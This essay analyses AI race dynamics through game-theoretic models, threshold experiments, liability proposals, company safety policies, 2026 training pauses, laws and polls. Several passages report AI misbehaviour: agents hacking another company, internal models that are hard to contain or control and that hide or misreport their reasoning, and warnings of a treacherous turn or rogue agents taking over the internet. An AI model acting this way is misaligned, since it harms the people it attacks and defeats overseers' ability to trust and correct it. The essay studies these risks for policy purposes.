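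If a misaligned AI system was already certain to kill everyone, switching off other systems would achieve nothing. But if its success depended on how many computers, factories and hospitals it could reach, withdrawing AI from them in time might save many lives. People who profit from continuing have an incentive to believe it is too late for restraint, so that claim needs strong evidence.

### Warnings that do not come true

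Someone who warns that the next step might cross an unknown threshold will usually see that step taken safely. If ten steps each carry a 10% risk of disaster, there is a 35% chance that all ten will be safe. A listener who mistook each warning for a prediction of disaster would then think the warner had been wrong ten times.

Even a careful listener should lose some confidence. Suppose this listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a fatal threshold lies somewhere in the next 100 steps and a 50% chance that there is no threshold at all.

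| Safe steps so far | Chance that a threshold lies ahead | Chance that the next step is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.91% |

After ninety safe steps, the listener is right to think the warnings are probably wrong. But the next step is nearly twice as dangerous as the first, because if there is a threshold, it must be close. Someone who considered only how much less credible the warnings had become would relax at the wrong time, as people do in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn.

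Many warnings worth heeding will be about harms that would not have happened. Suppose a step would bring $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so people should not take the step. If they turned down a hundred such steps, about 99 of those decisions would have prevented nothing, and they wouldn't know which one had mattered because they never took the steps.

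People who warn of smaller dangers can regain trust when one of their warnings comes true, but people who warn of extinction can't, because nobody would be left to admit they had been right. That isn't a reason to believe them, and acting on a mistaken warning can do great harm. Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that campaigners against nuclear power made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change.

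People might protect their credibility by keeping quiet until they are sure of the danger, but when the threshold is unknown, someone may cross it before then. They could instead give a probability with each warning and say in advance what a safe result would and wouldn't show. A forecaster who puts the risk of the next model at 1% has also predicted that it will probably be harmless, and should lose little credibility when it is. But a company with billions of dollars at stake will find a 1% warning much easier to ignore than a confident prediction of disaster.

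## Several developers, private gains and shared losses

A company may also ignore a 1% warning because it expects a competitor to take the same dangerous step anyway, and the competitor may then collect the gain. A planner doesn't face this problem, because nobody else takes a step the planner gives up.

Having several developers also makes a bad decision more likely. Suppose five companies independently decide whether to take a step that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%.

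### "Somebody else will do it"

Suppose a company's next step in AI development carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, and a rival will take that step with 90% probability if the company doesn't. The risk is 5% if the company goes ahead and 4.5% (0.9 × 5%) if it stops. By going ahead, the company adds only half a percentage point of risk and keeps the whole private gain.

Suppose everything the company's owners have, including their lives, is worth 100 to them. The step would add 2, and a catastrophe would leave them with nothing.

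| Company | Rival | Risk | Expected value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step | Either choice | 5% | 0.95 × 102 = 96.9 |
| Stops | Takes the step with 90% probability | 4.5% | 0.955 × 100 = 95.5 |
| Stops | Would stop too | 0% | 100 |

The owners do better by stopping if they think the rival's chance of going ahead is below 62%, and by going ahead if they think it is higher. The rival can reason the same way, so each company may correctly conclude that it adds very little risk, even though the two together cause all of it.

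This reasoning assumes that a second company adds no risk by taking the same step. That is right if the step would either cause the catastrophe whichever company took it or be safe for all of them. But if each company's model has an independent 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, going ahead raises the total risk from 4.5% to 9.3%. The expected value of going ahead is then only 92.5, so the owners should stop even though the rival probably won't. Companies that train their models in similar ways are probably somewhere between these two cases.

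### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

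A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly might let a team overtake a close rival, but it also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, these balance when

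s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With five teams instead of two, each team would have won anyway only one time in five, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
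| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can use it to see when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance otherwise, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

More teams can occasionally reduce the danger. When μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

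The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another, so the model leaves out the main benefit of information, which is that it lets a team check whether its rivals are holding back.

### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why companies go faster than they would under a common rule. Each company counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause, and each hopes to win customers from the others by arriving first.

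In the model, three laboratories advance from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan again starts from a 75% risk at full speed and adjusts the strength of competition until the laboratories choose to race at that speed.

| Three laboratories | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | – | 33% |
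| No prize for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing either reason lowers the risk a great deal, because each makes the other worse. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take more risk for the same prize. The risk also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize accounts for a smaller share of the improvement. The common rule is also the rule that would be best for the laboratories, so it leaves out losses to everyone else.

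*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off, because each would rather get there itself than let a rival do so.

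*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that a larger catastrophe would not deter the racers at all. In the example above, if the rival is certain to take the step, the owners compare 0.95 × 102 with 0.95 × 100. If the risk were 50%, they would compare 0.5 × 102 with 0.5 × 100 and still go ahead. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, so it doesn't affect their decision. For the same reason, the paper predicts that smaller disasters would fail as warnings.

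This conclusion holds only if one racer's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. If stopping makes the rival even slightly more likely to stop, a large enough catastrophe is again a reason to stop.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

People have faced a similar problem in the laboratory, for much smaller stakes. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each student also had a separate €20 that they couldn't spend. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, partly out of that €20.

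Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the spin of a wheel set it after they had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What the group knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
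| Threshold, but not the exact loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss, but not the exact threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither exactly | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a student who withholds the last chip needed saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to the student but costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, but nine-tenths of that goes to the other members.

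Students facing an unknown threshold pledged about 16 chips each but bought about 8. When students knew the threshold, almost all kept their pledges.

The same arithmetic predicts how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. A €1 chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played with different ranges. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. No group avoided it when the threshold was between 140 and 160.

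A warning that arrives partway through may come too late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned more about where the threshold was. A warning that narrowed it to within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation, though not reliably, and a vaguer warning did not increase it.

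### What students can tell us about AI companies

Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind but did not tell the students, so their results don't depend on what people think about the climate, and the incentives could apply to other thresholds. The results are good evidence that groups can agree on an ambitious goal and still fall short because each member gains by contributing less.

The amounts are a bigger problem. By the formula in these experiments, a loss of €95 or more per person would have made it worthwhile to buy enough chips even when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, as long as everyone else did too. AI developers would lose their lives in a catastrophe, so a very uncertain danger threshold needn't prevent cooperation if they believe in the danger. But the students knew that a threshold existed and exactly how likely each value was, while AI developers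 disagree about both.

The members of each group were also equals who met once and could not punish anyone. AI companies are unequal, deal with each other repeatedly and answer to governments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closer to their situation because its players chose between safe and unsafe development as a race unfolded. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a real catastrophe would also kill the losers of the race.

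### A game of trust

One objection to this description of AI development, associated with the AI researcher Katja Grace, is that nobody has a reason to win the race if winning means dying. Each developer would want to stop as long as the others did, and the main obstacle would be a lack of trust.

A small change to the earlier example shows when this is true. Suppose a company that takes the step alone wins business from its rival, but neither gains if both take it. The risk is still 5%, whether one company or both take the step.

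| What happens | Value to the company if the prize is 2 | Value to the company if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 100 | 100 |
| Only the company goes ahead | 96.9 | 104.5 |
| Both go ahead | 95 | 95 |
| Only the rival goes ahead | 93.1 | 85.5 |

With a prize of 10, the company does better by going ahead regardless of what the rival does. Both companies therefore go ahead and end up with 95 instead of the 100 they would get if both stopped, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 2, the company does better by making the same choice as the rival, which is a trust game. It should stop if it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that the rival will stop. The prisoner's dilemma replaces the trust game when the prize exceeds about 5.3.

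The game the companies are playing therefore depends on how large the prize is relative to the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers try their own estimates.

Each company's choice depends on how large it thinks the risk is. If one company thinks the risk is 1% instead of 5%, it values going ahead alone at 101 even with the smaller prize, so it will continue even if its rival stops. Trust is also harder in a larger group. If a company has five rivals and each is 80% likely to stop, the chance that all five will stop is only 33%.

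Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states fear the catastrophe enough, they pause without an agreement. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are almost level. At intermediate levels of fear, they may face a trust game, or the leader may pause while the other state races to catch up. Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller.

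Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as evidence that fear of losing control is growing. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence is mostly about the views of the public and researchers, and less about those of the two states' leaders.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

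The model has two firms that each develop a technology until they stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed. If the firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

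A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. For example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If racing carries an average hazard rate below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 5% and 10%, they might race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, they won't both keep racing.

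Firms that care only about profit can therefore accept an alarming hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of the firms' profits. If executives also cared about their own lives and other people's, they would slow down at a lower hazard rate.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would make companies weigh more of the risk they impose on others. In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to 33% if liability made each laboratory take account of all the danger its research added for the others.

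Real liability would fall well short of that because no company can pay for extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. Courts could charge for that risk only after an accident that people survived. If such an accident had a 1% chance of happening, the courts would need to add $8 trillion to the damages, almost six times what Anthropic is worth.

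*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability would still deter companies in advance, since they can't tell whether a misaligned system would cause a disaster they could survive or one they couldn't. Both kinds of disaster come from the same failure, so precautions against one should help prevent the other. This is persuasive for faults that first appear in small accidents, but less so for a treacherous turn, in which the first visible harm may be fatal.

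Aguirre's proposal for strict liability also includes safe harbours, which would protect developers of more limited systems from that liability. That protection would be worth having even if nobody ever collected the full damages.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before anything went wrong. If a law required $100 billion of cover and an insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, the company would pay at least $1 billion a year. The insurer would have reason to inspect the company and to charge it less if it took better precautions. The insurer would also give overconfident executives an outside estimate of the risk.

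But an insurer never has to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no commercial reason to include that risk in the premium. It also has no record of past disasters to help it estimate the risk of even smaller disasters. A government could add its own charge for the risk of extinction, but setting the right amount would be as hard as setting the tax on chips that Jones considers.

### Sharing the gains

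Another approach is to make winning less valuable. In the example with a prize of 10, suppose the winner had to give half of it to the other company. Going ahead alone would then be worth 99.75, slightly less than the 100 from both stopping, so the dilemma would become a trust game. The companies would still go ahead if each expected the other to.

*Strategic Preemption* suggests sharing the gains through windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Such promises would be hard to enforce against a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world. States would find it harder still to share a military advantage.

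Laboratories could also all publish their findings about capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice they would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The model also leaves out possible criminal misuse of the published findings.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which would leave fewer teams and reduce the enmity between them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation helps in some circumstances. But consolidation would leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, and critics of government intervention already worry that intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

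### Verified agreements

In a trust game, an agreement to stop only needs to give each developer confidence that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by carrying on even when everyone else stops, so the agreement also needs penalties for carrying on.

Verification matters most for work that companies do in private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can develop models internally for some time before rivals see them. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

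Better information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can at first tempt each firm to put off stopping until the other has stopped, because waiting has become less dangerous. Speeding up detection further removes the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are. A company may be more inclined to cut corners if it learns that its rival is almost level. Learning that the rival has stopped may instead let it stop too. Inspectors could try to confirm that companies were keeping to the agreement without revealing how capable their models were.

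Aguirre proposes counting the computing power that companies use and building limits into the chips. Only a few companies make these chips, so inspectors would know where to start. But more efficient training methods would let a developer that cheats do more with the same chips, so the limits would have to become stricter as methods improve.

An agreement also has to cover the right developers and the right behaviour. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only part of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every laboratory. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories use some of the extra safety to race faster.

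Developers who are behind may have the most reason to stay out of an agreement, as in Roussel and colleagues' case of a leader that pauses and a follower that doesn't. After their experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that fear of an uncertain threshold was not enough to sustain an agreement, and recommended measures such as trade restrictions against countries that refuse to join. For AI, the obvious equivalent is to deny those countries chips, which works only until they can make their own.

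## What companies and governments have done as AI grew more valuable

AI developers have no verified agreement about when to stop, but several companies have published their own promises about when they would pause. Those promises are a first test of the claim that caution gets harder to sustain as AI becomes more valuable.

### Promises to pause

A frontier AI safety policy typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company needs before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with one.

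In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording PC Gamer quotes, if its models improved faster than its safety procedures. It dropped this promise in February 2026, midway through a 12-month period in which its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure.

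Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, the company may never think it is far enough ahead for that promise to apply.

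There is a reasonable case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a careless one, and the old rule allowed nothing between stopping and carrying on. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and a promise to pause is similarly most useful when a company has the most to gain by breaking it.

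Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them no longer trust any laboratory's promises. The new policy led to the August risk report and METR's critical reviews of it, so outsiders now know more about the danger, but they have less assurance that Anthropic would stop because of it.

OpenAI's rules on pausing have changed less. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, a draft from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with a "High" capability before deploying it. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI has to do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In both versions, OpenAI judges whether its own safeguards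 are good enough.

The 2025 version also made tests for disinformation voluntary and added a clause that allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) quoted critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

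These conditions are stricter than simply allowing OpenAI to follow its competitors, but the condition about overall risk may not restrain it much. Like the two rival companies in the earlier example, OpenAI could argue that taking a step a competitor has already taken adds little risk.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or add further protocols, so even the first version did not require a pause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is the fourth version. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that it calls for stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The analysis judges this version an improvement but finds that it still relies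 on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

ConductAtlas describes a Google DeepMind rule requiring an internal body to approve a documented safety case before broad deployment. It adds that the company's security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is true because thieves can steal a similar model from whichever company guards it worst, but each company could also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

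### Models held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training several times, at some cost to themselves.

| 2026 | What the company held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic: public release of its model Mythos | Development of later models |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and sales of existing models |
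| September | OpenAI: its stock market listing | Private fundraising |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new advanced models | Sales of existing models and internal use of stronger ones |

Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Scientific American. The company gave up sales to the general public, but withholding the model also advertised how capable it was.

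OpenAI's August pause followed the July hack by its agents and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company isolated its training systems from the internet, kept many workloads shut down until they met the new standard, and expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When an alarm goes off for a serious violation, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule the violation out within 30 minutes.

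This is the clearest case of a company keeping a promise to be careful during development. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had hacked another company. Before then, it had not monitored all the training in which models used tools. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking. Anthropic was comparing its own models with GPT-6 Astra by early November, so the model came into general use less than three months after the August announcement.

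Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

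Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised that by a fifth, a six-week training delay postpones roughly $1.6 billion of sales. The company had released its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, earlier the same month, so it was less likely than usual to lose customers by waiting.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. With the company worth $1.4 trillion, a rise of only 1% would add $14 billion, several times the postponed sales. Other news may have moved the price that day, but so far Anthropic's caution does not look expensive for its shareholders.

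### What happens to a model that stays inside

Withholding a model from the public removes only some of its danger and value. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models.

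Two dozen people are too few to show how common this view is at companies with thousands of employees, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, they have seen models that outsiders haven't, and neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

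Results from unreleased models help explain why companies want to keep them. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and one of OpenAI's helped solve hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models also carried out the July hack. Unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, which is both useful and alarming. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers formed an emergency group to review it.

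One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products based on their work, for example in science. This would protect the public from direct misuse. But if such a model helped build its successor, the company could approach the danger threshold as fast as before, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. The company would also have a powerful tool that its customers and competitors lacked.

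A pause in releases is weak evidence that development has slowed. A limit on using new models for AI research would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic has adopted a mild one. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

### Calls for a slower pace

In their July letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project interprets pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

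In June, Amodei complained about how slowly governments were responding. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he called for slower AI development and warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months.

Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's support was the most surprising, because a person quoted in Scientific American a few months earlier had predicted that he "would never slow down".

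David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspected that the call to slow down AI was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was another bid for capture or "an election-season psyop".

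On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Sacks treated it as proof that they had accepted responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start.

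Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
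- Governments could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had fallen behind their capabilities.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. This would matter most if AI research became very fast. If each model could build its successor in a month, there would be twelve generations a year with no wait, about eight with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, and three or four with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If building a successor took a year, even the longer wait would have much less effect.

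Amodei still opposes a pause. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits, because authoritarian states might build it first, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In September he had also written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so the safest speed in his plan depends on a rival, as the companies' own promises do.

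Other leaders spoke out on the same day as Amodei, but they did not all support the same plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, yet calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI wants laboratories to prove their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

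Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. A law could exempt small developers, though safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

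The suspicion extends beyond the White House. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, supports regulation but argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, says that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

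### Laws and talks between states

Federal oversight of AI in the United States is still voluntary. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews. They finished it by August, but the White House reportedly had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would lead the government to object to a release.

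Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July, Illinois passed a similar law that also makes it the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

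These laws make it harder for companies to hide problems, but they don't set a capability level at which development must stop. Each company largely decides how strict its own framework is, so it could loosen a promise to pause and still comply by publishing the revised framework. The fines are also small relative to the largest companies' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

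A federal law could be stronger than the state laws, or it could replace them with something weaker. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a single federal framework should override state laws because rules that differ by state are costly and confusing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

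The United States and China have begun to talk about the danger without agreeing to slow down. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should be "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

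US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An incident channel could help each country learn about dangerous failures in the other. But neither country has accepted a limit on training or let inspectors into its data centres, so neither can be confident that the other would slow down too.

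### What the public wants

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls support the moderates' prediction that the public will favour action as the danger gets closer. They don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, because the questions didn't mention any trade-off. Someone could also say that AI is moving too fast because they are worried about their job or electricity bill rather than extinction.

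In September, members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials see the industry's leaders as a political liability. But eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

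### Whether caution has weakened

In February, while its revenue was rising fast, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and gave competition as a reason. This fits the prediction that caution will weaken. Events in the second half of the year fit it much less well. OpenAI stopped some training, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, and both asked for limits that they had not asked for when their products were worth far less.

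But the delays are short. Six weeks is less than a tenth of the 16-month pause in Bostrom's scenario. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months in 2019, when it had little revenue to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so their caution has not stopped them from developing more capable models. It has delayed some training runs and made them safer, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

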